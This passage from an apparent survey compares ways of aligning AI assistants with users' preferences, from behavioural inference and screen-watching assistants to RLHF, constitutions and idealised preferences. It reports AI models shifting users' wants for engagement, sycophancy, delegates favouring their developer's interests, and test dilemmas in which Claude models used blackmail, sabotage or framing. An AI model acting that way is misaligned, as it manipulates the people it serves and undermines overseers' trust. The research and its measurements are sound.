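The rewards alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. If the example involved piano practice, which the viewer dislikes at first and comes to love, instead of angry clips, every reward could stay the same, yet many people would now want the AI to persist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allows harmful influence in some cases or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

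### Limits on induced change

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious remedy that permits a course of action only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. If doing nothing means showing the channels the viewer follows, the rule forbids the angry clips, because the viewer who wants to unwind scores them at −30 instead of 20. But it also forbids the piano practice for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the rule would allow only inaction.

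*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change people and proposes limits on how they do so. It divides a person's preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | What the AI must avoid | Would the angry clips pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Lasting conflict between the layers | No, if the viewer craves the clips but still values calm |
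| Reflective endorsement | An outcome the person would reject at the end | Yes, if the changed viewer approves |
| Bounded influence | Moving wants too far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy | It depends on the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Making the person's factual beliefs less accurate | Yes, unless the clips mislead |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Narrowing the person's options while unsure what they want | No, if the habit makes calm evenings harder to choose |

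Bounded influence adds up over time the distance between the person's expected wants with the AI and their expected wants under the baseline, and requires the sum to stay within a budget B. In the video example, if the distance counts as 1 on each evening when the viewer wants anger, showing angry clips throughout uses 9 units. With a budget of 3, an AI that maximises current wants would show the followed channels for six evenings and angry clips for the last four, and score 24. This is more than the 20 it would score by leaving the viewer's wants alone, so it would use the whole budget. The budget must be below 2 to remove the incentive to change the viewer's wants.

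The formula also has a gap because it compares expected wants. An AI equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would close this gap.

Choosing the baseline is harder. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that for an educational system the baseline might be a human tutor, and acknowledges that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline when their existing wants come from addiction or discrimination. The proposal also leaves open how to measure wants and how large the budgets should be. Nobody has yet used the framework to train a system.

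### Holdout groups and long-run outcomes

A company could estimate the baseline by withholding a new model from a random group of users and comparing their wants with everyone else's. This is the most practical of the remedies, since companies already run such experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe two that ran long enough for the early results to reverse. But a comparison of averages can easily miss harm to a few people. Suppose a model shifts the wants of 2 percent of users by one standard deviation and leaves the rest unchanged. The average then moves by 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual formula, a company would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A large service has enough users, but it would also have to ask them what they want, because it could not tell a new taste from an old one by their clicks.

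Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the training conversations, where the harm first appears. This would complement the holdout group, since inspection can reveal a pattern that the averages hide, and the comparison between groups can show whether a worrying pattern has lasting effects.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people tire of. But training a system to maximise long-term satisfaction also gives it more time to change what satisfies users. Using long-term outcomes as a check before release is safer, but not perfectly safe, because a company that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best result is also optimising for that result.

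OpenAI also said that it would test for sycophancy before each release, and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. It also added prompts to take a break during long sessions, and said its aim was "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said that the company tracks whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That October, after some users complained that the new model was cold, the head of ChatGPT announced a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This goal is compatible with the safeguards, but it measures only whether people return, and the withdrawn update had done well on that measure.

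*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a different target for AI systems, which is to support human flourishing as each user defines it. It lists "engagement hacking" among the failures of current alignment. Under the proposal, a person could authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their longer-term goals, and others could choose one that simply follows instructions. The agenda does not commit any of the companies to a policy.

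Requiring viewers to authorise changes to their preferences would at least distinguish the piano lessons from the angry clips, which the rewards could not do. A viewer who asks for lessons has agreed to become someone who enjoys practising, but nobody asked the viewer of the angry clips whether they wanted to change. The agreement has to come before the influence, because a viewer who already wants angry clips would agree to more of them.

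## Inferring a user's interests while the assistant is working

An assistant can learn about one person without changing its parameters by maintaining a written description of them, which it reads before acting for them. The person can also read the description and dispute it. A company that instead trains a model on its users' behaviour gives them all the same model, and no user can inspect what it has learned about them.

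### From screenshots to a description

In 2025 Omar Shaikh and colleagues introduced General User Models (GUM), which build such a description from ordinary computer use. A language model turns screenshots into short statements about the person and revises them as new screenshots arrive. Many of the statements are plain facts, such as that someone is applying for PhD programmes this year. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that facts like these cover what a person does but not why. An assistant that relies on them may help a student use ChatGPT to do more of her homework when she needs to learn the subject.

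Their own system, Dawn, tries to infer motives:

1. Dawn takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and does not save those that show sensitive websites.
2. A language model writes short factual observations about what the person did.
3. For each day, a stronger model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with one another. It writes an *insight* for each group, which is a guess about the person's motives with the evidence attached.
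4. The model then groups the daily insights in the same way, to find motives that recur across days.
5. From the latest screenshots, Dawn lists the tasks the person is working on and scores, from 0 to 1, how much it would help to know the person. It drops any task that scores 0.75 or less.
6. For each remaining task, it retrieves the two most relevant insights and proposes actions.
7. If the person agrees to an action, an AI agent carries it out.

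One observation can support several insights. Someone who spends a morning on administrative tasks may be taking on too much if they have just volunteered for extra duties, or avoiding harder work if their important tasks are unfinished. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to choose between such interpretations, so Dawn relies on what a language model has learned about people from text.

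In one case, a woman was writing a report on AI and social media. An ordinary agent offered to draft an outline with sources. Dawn had inferred that she switched between apps when she felt unsure of her work, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with planned breaks.

### Whether people recognise themselves

Zhao and colleagues tested the insights on nine people, who recorded their screens for at least four days. Each person then rated statements that GUM and the new method had generated about them, from −3 to +3.

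| Statement to rate | GUM | Behavior latticing |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| It reveals something important about who I am | −0.37 | 1.17 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights are deeper but no less accurate, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That conclusion is generous, since a study with nine people and 174 ratings could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy. A loss is also plausible because a guess about motives can be wrong in more ways than a factual claim.

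In a second test, twelve other people rated 140 proposed actions on a scale from 1 to 7. Half came from Dawn and half from an agent that knew about the task but had no insights into the person. Dawn's proposals scored higher for addressing people's underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84), and both sets scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This supports using some description of the person but does not show that insights work better than GUM's statements, because neither agent had those statements. People also judged whether the proposals sounded right for them before they could know whether the actions would help. When agents carried out a sample of the actions, they completed 72 percent, and people rated the quality slightly below neutral.

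Some of the errors were judgements about what was good for someone. One insight treated a participant's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was a problem, though he briefly wondered whether he cooked too much. Another participant found that several insights were true of her only during spring break.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

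Zhao and colleagues suggest adding estimates of uncertainty, which would help an assistant decide whether to act on a guess. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the person if they want it and −3 if they don't, and the attention a question takes up counts as −0.2. If the assistant's confidence that they want the action is p, acting is worth p − 3(1 − p) on average, asking is worth p − 0.2 (if the person answers correctly), and silence is worth 0. The assistant should stay silent when p is below 20 percent, ask when it is between 20 and 93 percent, and act when it is higher. Treating sovereignty as a constraint would remove the upper threshold for decisions that are the person's own, so the assistant would ask before acting on them however confident it was.

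*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that uses each person's reactions to learn when to offer help. A model looks at the latest screenshots and a memory built with GUM, then writes down what the person did, what they probably want, and a reason for either offering help or staying silent. Coco counts an accepted offer as a correct decision and a rejected one as a mistake. An assistant that learned only from these reactions could avoid rejection by never offering anything, so Coco also searches its records for moments when it should have offered help, such as when the person kept repeating an operation or asked an AI for help. It then uses all these cases to rewrite its own instructions.

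Shao and colleagues had ten people use Coco for a week and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its offers that people welcomed with the share of wanted offers that it made. An assistant would score 0.5 if people welcomed half its offers and it made half the offers they wanted. Coco's average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The true final score is probably lower, because the researchers counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help, and people who wanted help did not always ask. Everyone used the version that adapts, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from Coco's learning and how much from people's growing familiarity with it.

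Coco also seems to learn more from people who want a lot of help. Shao and colleagues tested it on four simulated users with Qwen3.5-9B, the same model as in the study. Adaptation raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who wanted as much automation as possible, but F1 stayed at 0.39 for a user who was trying to learn and wanted help only when stuck. Across all four users, the rate of unwanted offers rose from 5 to 25 percent. A person who wants to do their own work might therefore have to reject many offers first.

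An assistant can learn how often to ask for approval. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the control people want over an assistant's actions as one of five kinds of preference, along with timing, priorities, tone and context. They first train a model on interactions with 1,000 simulated people. On each real user's device, they then adjust the model's internal activity in response to simple feedback, without changing its parameters. In a study of 34 people, participants reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted to them. But if the assistant learns from feedback when to ask, someone who approves every request out of habit may teach it to stop asking. The person can avoid this by setting a fixed rule, such as "always ask before purchases over $50".

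### Goals that people can revise

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026, *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*) built Tempo to infer people's long-term goals. It has the most developed way for people to correct an assistant's description of them. Someone who prices flats in another city and messages their partner about schools may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models cannot always determine which goal a person has, so the person should have the final say.

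Tempo starts with twelve questions about the person's roles, routines, worries and priorities. It then sorts what appears on the screen into four levels: single operations (such as a search), actions, recurring activities and long-term goals. It scores its confidence in its inferences from 1 to 10, with higher scores for activities supported by more varied evidence. The person can open any goal to see the activities and screenshots behind it. They can rewrite a goal, merge it with another, move an activity to a different goal, or remove anything that is wrong. The program blocks any later update that would change wording the person has edited.

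Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week, alongside two simpler versions, and then rated the goals.

| Version | Goals per person | Goals rated accurate | How well the whole set represented the person (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tempo | 4.9 | 80% | 0.81 |
| Without the person's answers | 6.1 | 79% | 0.86 |
| Without the answers or the four levels | 6.6 | 79% | 0.26 |

Sapkota and colleagues published these ratings but not how many goals people kept, rewrote or deleted. With about five goals per person, 80 percent means that each person typically had one goal that they would not even somewhat agree was accurate. Neither people's answers about their lives nor the levels made individual goals more accurate. The answers did help Tempo find goals that people cared about. People said that 87 percent of the goals mattered to them when Tempo had the answers, compared with 73 percent when it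 did not.

People also found it easier to correct goals when they could see the activities and actions behind them. On average, they rated their understanding of why Tempo had inferred a goal at 2.14 with this information, and at 0 when they could see only screenshots. The two displays showed different sets of goals, which may account for some of the difference.

### Privacy and the limits of correction

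The three systems give people different kinds of control.

| System | Where it processes screenshots | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | On remote servers, under agreements that keep the data private | Add information and decide whether to run a proposed action |
| Tempo | On Google's servers, though it stores screenshots and goals on the device | Exclude apps, pause recording, and edit or remove goals and evidence |
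| Coco | On the person's own hardware | Rate or dismiss offers, and ask for help |

Coco shows that a powerful home computer can handle the observation, since its model ran on a single consumer graphics card. Keeping the observation there protects people from the companies that run AI models, but not from someone who gets into the computer. Sapkota and colleagues point out that a list of inferred goals may be more sensitive than any one screenshot, and recommend protecting it like a password. Screenshots also contain messages from friends and relatives, who have not agreed to be recorded. An outsider might change what the system infers about the user, as a spam email did in earlier research on user models.

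Editing a goal only helps people who know what is wrong with it. One participant could tell that a goal was mistaken but did not know the right one, and wanted several alternatives to choose from. Others accepted goals without checking the evidence because they liked what they read. Sapkota and colleagues connect this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague personality descriptions as uniquely their own. The same effect could have raised the ratings of Dawn's insights. Researchers could test for it by mixing in insights about other participants.

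Being observed also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp for the week. A system that learned from that week would have partly learned how they wanted to appear. The goals were mostly about work, since much of life happens away from the computer.

If Tempo keeps an edited goal exactly as someone wrote it, the goal may remain after the person stops wanting it, so Sapkota and colleagues suggest asking people to revisit old goals. A rejected goal may also come back in different words, which makes it hard for a program to recognise. The participants edited their goals only once, so the study could not show whether corrections improve what Tempo infers later.

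Someone may also delete an accurate but unwelcome insight, such as one about how late they stay up. Personal sovereignty entitles them to do so, even if the assistant then serves their interests less well.

### How well models infer unstated preferences

People's ratings of their own profiles don't measure whether an assistant can use what it infers. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 480 tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. In one example, a user asks how long a journey will take without saying how they will travel. The agent has to infer from their past sessions that they cycle, and give the cycling time. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the six agents completed.

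| What the agent had | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| A preference inferred from past sessions | 15.6% | 12.7% |
| A full list of the user's preferences | 68.3% | 51.0% |
| The one preference that mattered | 82.9% | 71.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored highest without being told the preference, at 15.6 percent. This is weak evidence of how well the leading models can infer preferences, because in every case a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, inferred the preference from parts of two past sessions and passed it on to the agent. Newer models have also replaced both models in the table. The sessions did contain evidence of the preferences, since two people who looked at 60 of the sessions identified the right preference 86 percent of the time.

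The test is also easier than real life in that no simulated user ever chose something they would regret, because an AI agent produced the past sessions after the researchers told it which preference to show.

Recording what a person turned down can improve the inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for Amazon shopping sessions in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*. A language model reconstructs the options on the page and separates the main alternatives from the irrelevant ones. It then writes several possible explanations of each choice, and later combines several assessments of the shopper's personality, weighted by confidence. They report that the resulting profiles did as well as or better than interview-based profiles on their prediction tasks. The method supplies the list of alternatives that revealed preference theory requires, although a shopper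 may not have noticed everything on the page.

### Checking a delegate from its choices

An assistant can have an accurate description of someone and still choose according to other preferences, such as a liking for restaurants that pay its developer. Suleymanov offers a way to detect this from the choices themselves. In the Luce Alignment Model, the probability that an AI picks option x from a menu S is

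P(x, S) = α · u(x)/Σ u(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σ v(y)

where the sums run over every option y on the menu. The positive numbers u(x) and v(x) measure how much the user and the AI favour x, and each fraction is a version of the noisy-choice formula. The AI follows the user's preferences with probability α, which Suleymanov calls *compliance*, and its own the rest of the time. *Alignment* is how similar u and v are. An AI with very different preferences may still choose well while α is close to 1, but a small drop in compliance could then do a lot of harm.

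Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone who likes noodles twice as much as soup and six times as much as pizza. The assistant's own preferences weight pizza eight times as heavily as noodles or soup, and α is 0.8.

| Who chooses | Menu | Noodles | Soup | Pizza | Ratio of noodles to soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Without pizza | 67% | 33% | – | 2.00 |
| User | With pizza | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.00 |
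| Assistant | Without pizza | 63% | 37% | – | 1.73 |
| Assistant | With pizza | 50% | 26% | 24% | 1.92 |

Adding pizza to the menu does not change the user's ratio of noodles to soup. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assistant's ratio does change, because its own preferences mostly lead it to order pizza when pizza is available, so its remaining orders for noodles and soup depend more on the user's preferences. Suleymanov proves that an AI's choices violate the property exactly when its preferences differ from the user's and α is strictly between 0 and 1.

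An observer who has both sets of choices can then work out α. They guess a value and subtract that share of the user's probabilities from the assistant's. If the guess is right, the remainder comes from the assistant's own preferences, so its ratio of noodles to soup should be the same on both menus. With a guess of 0.5, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.8, so the guess is wrong. With 0.8, both ratios are 1, and the remainder on the larger menu also shows the eight-to-one preference for pizza.

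An observer who sees only the assistant's choices can still recover the two sets of preferences in almost all cases, provided there are at least four options. But they cannot tell which set is the user's, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same choices. They could conclude that the assistant follows one ranking 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, but would have to assume that the first is the user's. Passing the test is also not reassuring by itself, since an AI that ignored its user completely would pass too.

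By the usual formula, the test would need about 7,000 lunches from each menu to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the assistant's ratio. A researcher could collect that many by querying the software repeatedly, but a customer could not. An observer would need only about 110 of the user's own lunches and 110 of the assistant's, all from the larger menu, to have the same chance of noticing that the assistant orders too much pizza.

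The model also assumes that the user's choices satisfy the property. Sen's dinner guest, who takes an apple only when it isn't the last one, violates the property. An assistant that had learned the guest's manners would seem to have preferences of its own. A fully compliant assistant also copies the user's choices, including the ones the user regrets.

### Telling a model how to weigh mistakes

A user can also say how bad different mistakes would be and leave the assistant to decide case by case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether models follow such instructions in four kinds of medical diagnosis. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of an illness and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these answers, the researchers estimated the penalties for mistakes that best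 explained the model's decisions. They then gave the model a set of penalties to use and repeated the estimate.

Suppose a model must decide whether to diagnose an illness. If it treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, it makes the diagnosis whenever the probability of illness is above 50 percent. If a user says that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should fall to 20 percent. A model that lowered its threshold only to 33 percent would be treating a missed illness as twice as bad. Yamin and colleagues count this as halfway because they measure progress in doublings.

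Models usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of cases when it reasoned at length and in 25 percent when it reasoned very little. Of the four models tested, DeepSeek-R1 moved in the wrong direction most often.

Asking a model what costs it uses cannot replace this test. When GPT-5 reasoned at length, the costs it reported explained 58 percent of its decisions, while the costs estimated from its behaviour explained 75 percent. When it reasoned very little, the figures were 24 and 82 percent.

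Models also deferred less when the prompt included a probability, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate. They acted as if avoiding deferral had become more important relative to avoiding mistakes. If personal assistants behave the same way, adding confidence scores to a user's profile could make an assistant act when it would otherwise have asked the user.

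## Comparison with other ways of giving AI systems values

Before an assistant observes anyone's behaviour, its developer has trained it, and this training affects when it asks questions, when it acts and which evidence it relies on. Developers mostly use ratings and written principles for this training, not records of how people live. Researchers have also proposed using idealised preferences, the norms of a role, or more structured descriptions of what people value. Like inferring interests from behaviour, each of these approaches needs some evidence about people and someone to decide what counts as a mistake. Each also has to deal with people changing and disagreeing with one another.

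### Ratings of answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the formula for noisy rationality with β set to 1. If 73 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is 1 higher than B's. Finally, the developers train the main model to write answers that earn high rewards.

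In RLHF, raters usually judge other people's conversations, and they follow instructions about what to look for, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that their ratings are therefore not really preferences. Someone who marks an answer as more helpful is judging how well it meets a standard, much as a dog show judge may give the prize to a breed they wouldn't choose as a pet. On this view, the ratings are examples of the developer's standards for a good answer, and RLHF teaches the model those standards.

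In the video example, raters might see that the viewer asked to stop after ten minutes, but not how the viewer felt the next morning. They would probably prefer a polite reminder over playing another video or blocking the app. The assistant would then give almost every viewer the same reminder, even those who had ignored the last twenty.

When raters disagree, the result depends on how training combines their answers. The standard method is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. If five raters compare three replies to a viewer who wants to stop watching at eleven (offering a time limit, giving tips, and saying that late nights are fine), the method favours the reply with the highest total across all five rankings.

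| Reply | Three raters' ranking | Two raters' ranking | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a limit | 1st (2 points each) | 3rd (0 points) | 6 |
| Give tips | 2nd (1 point each) | 1st (2 points each) | 7 |
| Say late nights are fine | 3rd (0 points) | 2nd (1 point each) | 2 |

The reply offering tips wins, although three of the five raters prefer the reply offering a limit. The limit would have won if the developers had compared only those two replies, so including a third reply that nobody ranks first changes what the model learns.

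The disagreements among real users are larger. A 2026 analysis of 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries found that 49 percent asked for AI to be truthful, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Even those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Some people asked for guardrails or a more human-like manner, and others rejected them. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction people cannot express by choosing between two answers.

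These percentages probably understate how many people want each value, since a person may want privacy without thinking to mention it. But the differences in meaning are a problem for any method that fits one reward model to everybody. A majority can also be wrong about what harms a minority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to the people most affected by a kind of answer, or letting some of them veto it.

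### A written constitution

A developer can also write down how a model should behave. In the original form of constitutional training, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle, revises it, and then trains on the revision. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude on both examples and rewards (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors.

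Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one way to turn such a text into training data:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, have Claude invent a user who wants advice on a difficult choice, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude review and improve the user's request.
4. Have Claude answer it, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
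5. Show Claude the relevant section and have it rewrite the answer to fit.
6. Train the model on the finished conversations.

The researchers tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the misconduct | 15% |
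| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss ethics and values | 3% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Examples that gave reasons for good behaviour helped more than examples that only showed it. The advice also worked with far less data, using 3 million tokens, while training on similar dilemmas took 85 million to reach about 1 percent. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

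Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score but did not reduce its misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. They then trained both on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The copies still differed on questions that resembled the documents, but not consistently in more realistic conversations. When they worked as agents, neither differed significantly from a copy trained without such documents. The results may differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic's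 documents dealt with the constitution itself, while OpenAI's dealt with fictional scenarios. OpenAI also left out the safety training that would normally reinforce the documents' effect.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalizes surprisingly well, but they measured serious misconduct. A model that avoids blackmail may still give poor help with everyday problems, such as staying up too late.

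Suppose the video assistant's constitution includes principles of respecting people's choices and caring about their long-term well-being. At ten past eleven these principles conflict, so the assistant's response depends on how it learned to balance them. If it was trained mostly on examples of an assistant explaining a concern and leaving the decision to the user, it would only mention the time and offer to set a limit. If its training covered only conversations, it might behave differently when it controls a phone.

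Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the constitution "the final authority" on how the company wants Claude to behave. Users can tell Claude what they want, but they cannot amend the constitution, which governs how Claude responds.

### What people would want on reflection

A system could instead try to predict what a person would want under better conditions and then act on that prediction. A modest version corrects for missing information. It might predict that a viewer who knew how tired they would be tomorrow would stop watching at half past eleven, and help them stop then. This works well if the viewer's only mistake is about how tired they will be. The system could also test its prediction by telling the viewer this and seeing how they react.

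Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everyone. An AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then use the wants that converge as its goal. People's wishes about one another's bedtimes may never converge. If they did converge on anything relevant, it might be on letting people decide how to spend their own evenings, and the assistant would then leave the viewer alone.

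The forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* doubts that anyone can tell whether the process of coherent extrapolated volition would converge, or whether it would always reach the same result. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it in 2004. Researchers still use the idea as an informal yardstick. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) compares the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus with that of a typical person, finds it close, and would probably choose Claude's. This is an intuition about character, since nobody has calculated either one.

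Even for one person, the prediction depends on what the idealised version knows and in what order they learn it. A viewer might decide to stop at eleven if they first studied their sleep records, but to keep watching if they first thought about how little time they have to themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies a deeper problem with people whose values really change. Someone who takes up a new way of life may be no better informed than before, so idealising them does not show whether their earlier or later values should count. If the assistant acts on its prediction when the viewer objects, it also overrides the viewer's actual wishes in favour of those of a hypothetical person.

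The evolutionary post proposes to define human values by the moral intuitions that evolution gave people. This would provide a theory of error, since people should be most likely to go wrong in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. Autoplay is one such condition, but so are books and electric light. The post also acknowledges that evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly rule out an AI killing everyone, but they would hardly help an assistant decide whether a parent should watch one more clip.

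### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should follow standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant knows that it may be wrong about what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It gives people's values priority over some of their immediate requests, lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and may refuse to help someone hurt others.

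Such an assistant would tell the viewer at ten past eleven that ten minutes had passed and ask whether they still wanted to stop. If they chose to continue, it would let them, and perhaps bring up the pattern at a calmer time. A program that the viewer had installed to enforce bedtimes would have a different role and should block the app.

Developers could train a model to follow the norms of an assistant's role with existing methods, by asking raters how a good assistant would behave or by writing the answer into a constitution. Role norms therefore change what a model should aim for more than how it learns. An assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but it learns how to help from standards that apply to every assistant. Role norms keep these two kinds of learning separate, whereas RLHF can confuse them.

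The approach differs most from the others when people conflict. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if an AI and everyone it serves maximise expected utility, and the AI follows their unanimous preferences, then its goal must be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose the viewer drives a school bus, and an extra hour of video benefits them by 3 but harms each of 20 children by 0.1 through added risk. With equal weights, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the AI encourages the viewer to watch. If each child's loss counts double, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the AI discourages it. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and Rothbard would have said that nobody can.

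*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that the people concerned negotiate a standard for AI systems to follow. For example, parents and bus drivers could agree that no assistant may help a driver stay up watching videos before an early shift. They could accept this rule without agreeing on how to compare an hour of video with a child's safety. Where a choice hardly affects others, people need no common rule and can each use an assistant that suits them.

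Real negotiations are slow, however, and the parties may not be equally powerful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using standards that people *would* agree to, which reduces the need for negotiation but brings back the problem of predicting what idealised people would want. Existing norms can also be bad. Many people would say that a good assistant does as it is told, and under this norm the viewer would get another video whenever they asked for one.

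### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to representing values as preferences or as plain text. A ranking of options mixes a person's values with their habits, addictions and responses to social pressure, and contains no reasons. Text can include reasons, but they argue that it does not reliably specify how principles relate to one another. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could follow that instruction by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems.

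This criticism applies more strongly to short lists of principles than to a document like Claude's constitution, which explains its values at length. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest models can learn from such explanations. But the explanations do not let anyone prove in advance how a model will apply them, which is part of what Edelman and colleagues want.

An alternative is a "thick" model of value, which restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. For example, the model might count something as a value only if it is part of living well and not merely a means to something else, or only if people judge that it improves on an earlier value.

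The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. It treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making an important choice. In one case, a language model interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and why. Some who began with an answer from the Bible came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted, more experienced people. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements link the values in a graph, which an algorithm can use to find the values the group considers wisest.

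In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent said that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but people can consider a process fair even when its result is wrong. The interviewer may also have influenced them, since the method relies on people changing how they describe their values during the interview. The process produces a list of values, so a developer would still have to train a model to follow them.

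An assistant of this kind would ask the viewer what they hoped to get from the hour. If the answer was quiet time after caring for children, it might suggest a film that ends at half past eleven, which would give them the quiet without autoplay. The method would have more trouble if the viewer said the videos were just funny. Edelman and colleagues want models to separate values from tastes and passing fads, but on Feinberg's view of sovereignty, a person is entitled to spend an evening on a taste.

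Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They also want companies and markets to use these models. For example, an intermediary could pay an AI company according to how much its users benefited by their own standards. That would give a video service a reason to consider how its users fare the next morning, if someone could measure the benefit in a way the service couldn't learn to game.

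### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Evidence | Who decides what counts as a mistake | When the person changes | When people conflict | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the person does | Whoever chooses the behavioural model | The estimate follows, even if the system caused the change | Needs a separate rule | Serving a habit the person regrets |
| Human ratings | Comparisons of answers, usually by other people | Raters, under the developer's instructions | Nothing, until the developer collects new ratings | Combines the ratings, much as a vote would | Answers that please raters but do not help |
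| Written constitution | A text, and examples based on it | The authors, and the model that applies the text | The text stays the same until its authors revise it | The authors set the principles | Good behaviour only in familiar situations |
| Idealised preferences | A prediction of what people would want | Whoever defines the ideal conditions | Counts changes that the idealised person would accept | Looks for wants that converge | Overriding a real person for an imagined one |
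| Role norms | Judgements of how a good assistant behaves | Those who negotiate the standard | Allows growth but forbids manipulation | Negotiates limits | Following a bad or one-sided norm |
| Richer models of value | Interviews about important choices | A theory of value, then the participants | Accepts changes that people consider wiser | Asks which value is wiser in that situation | Dismissing wants that do not fit the theory |

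### The statistical case against observed behaviour

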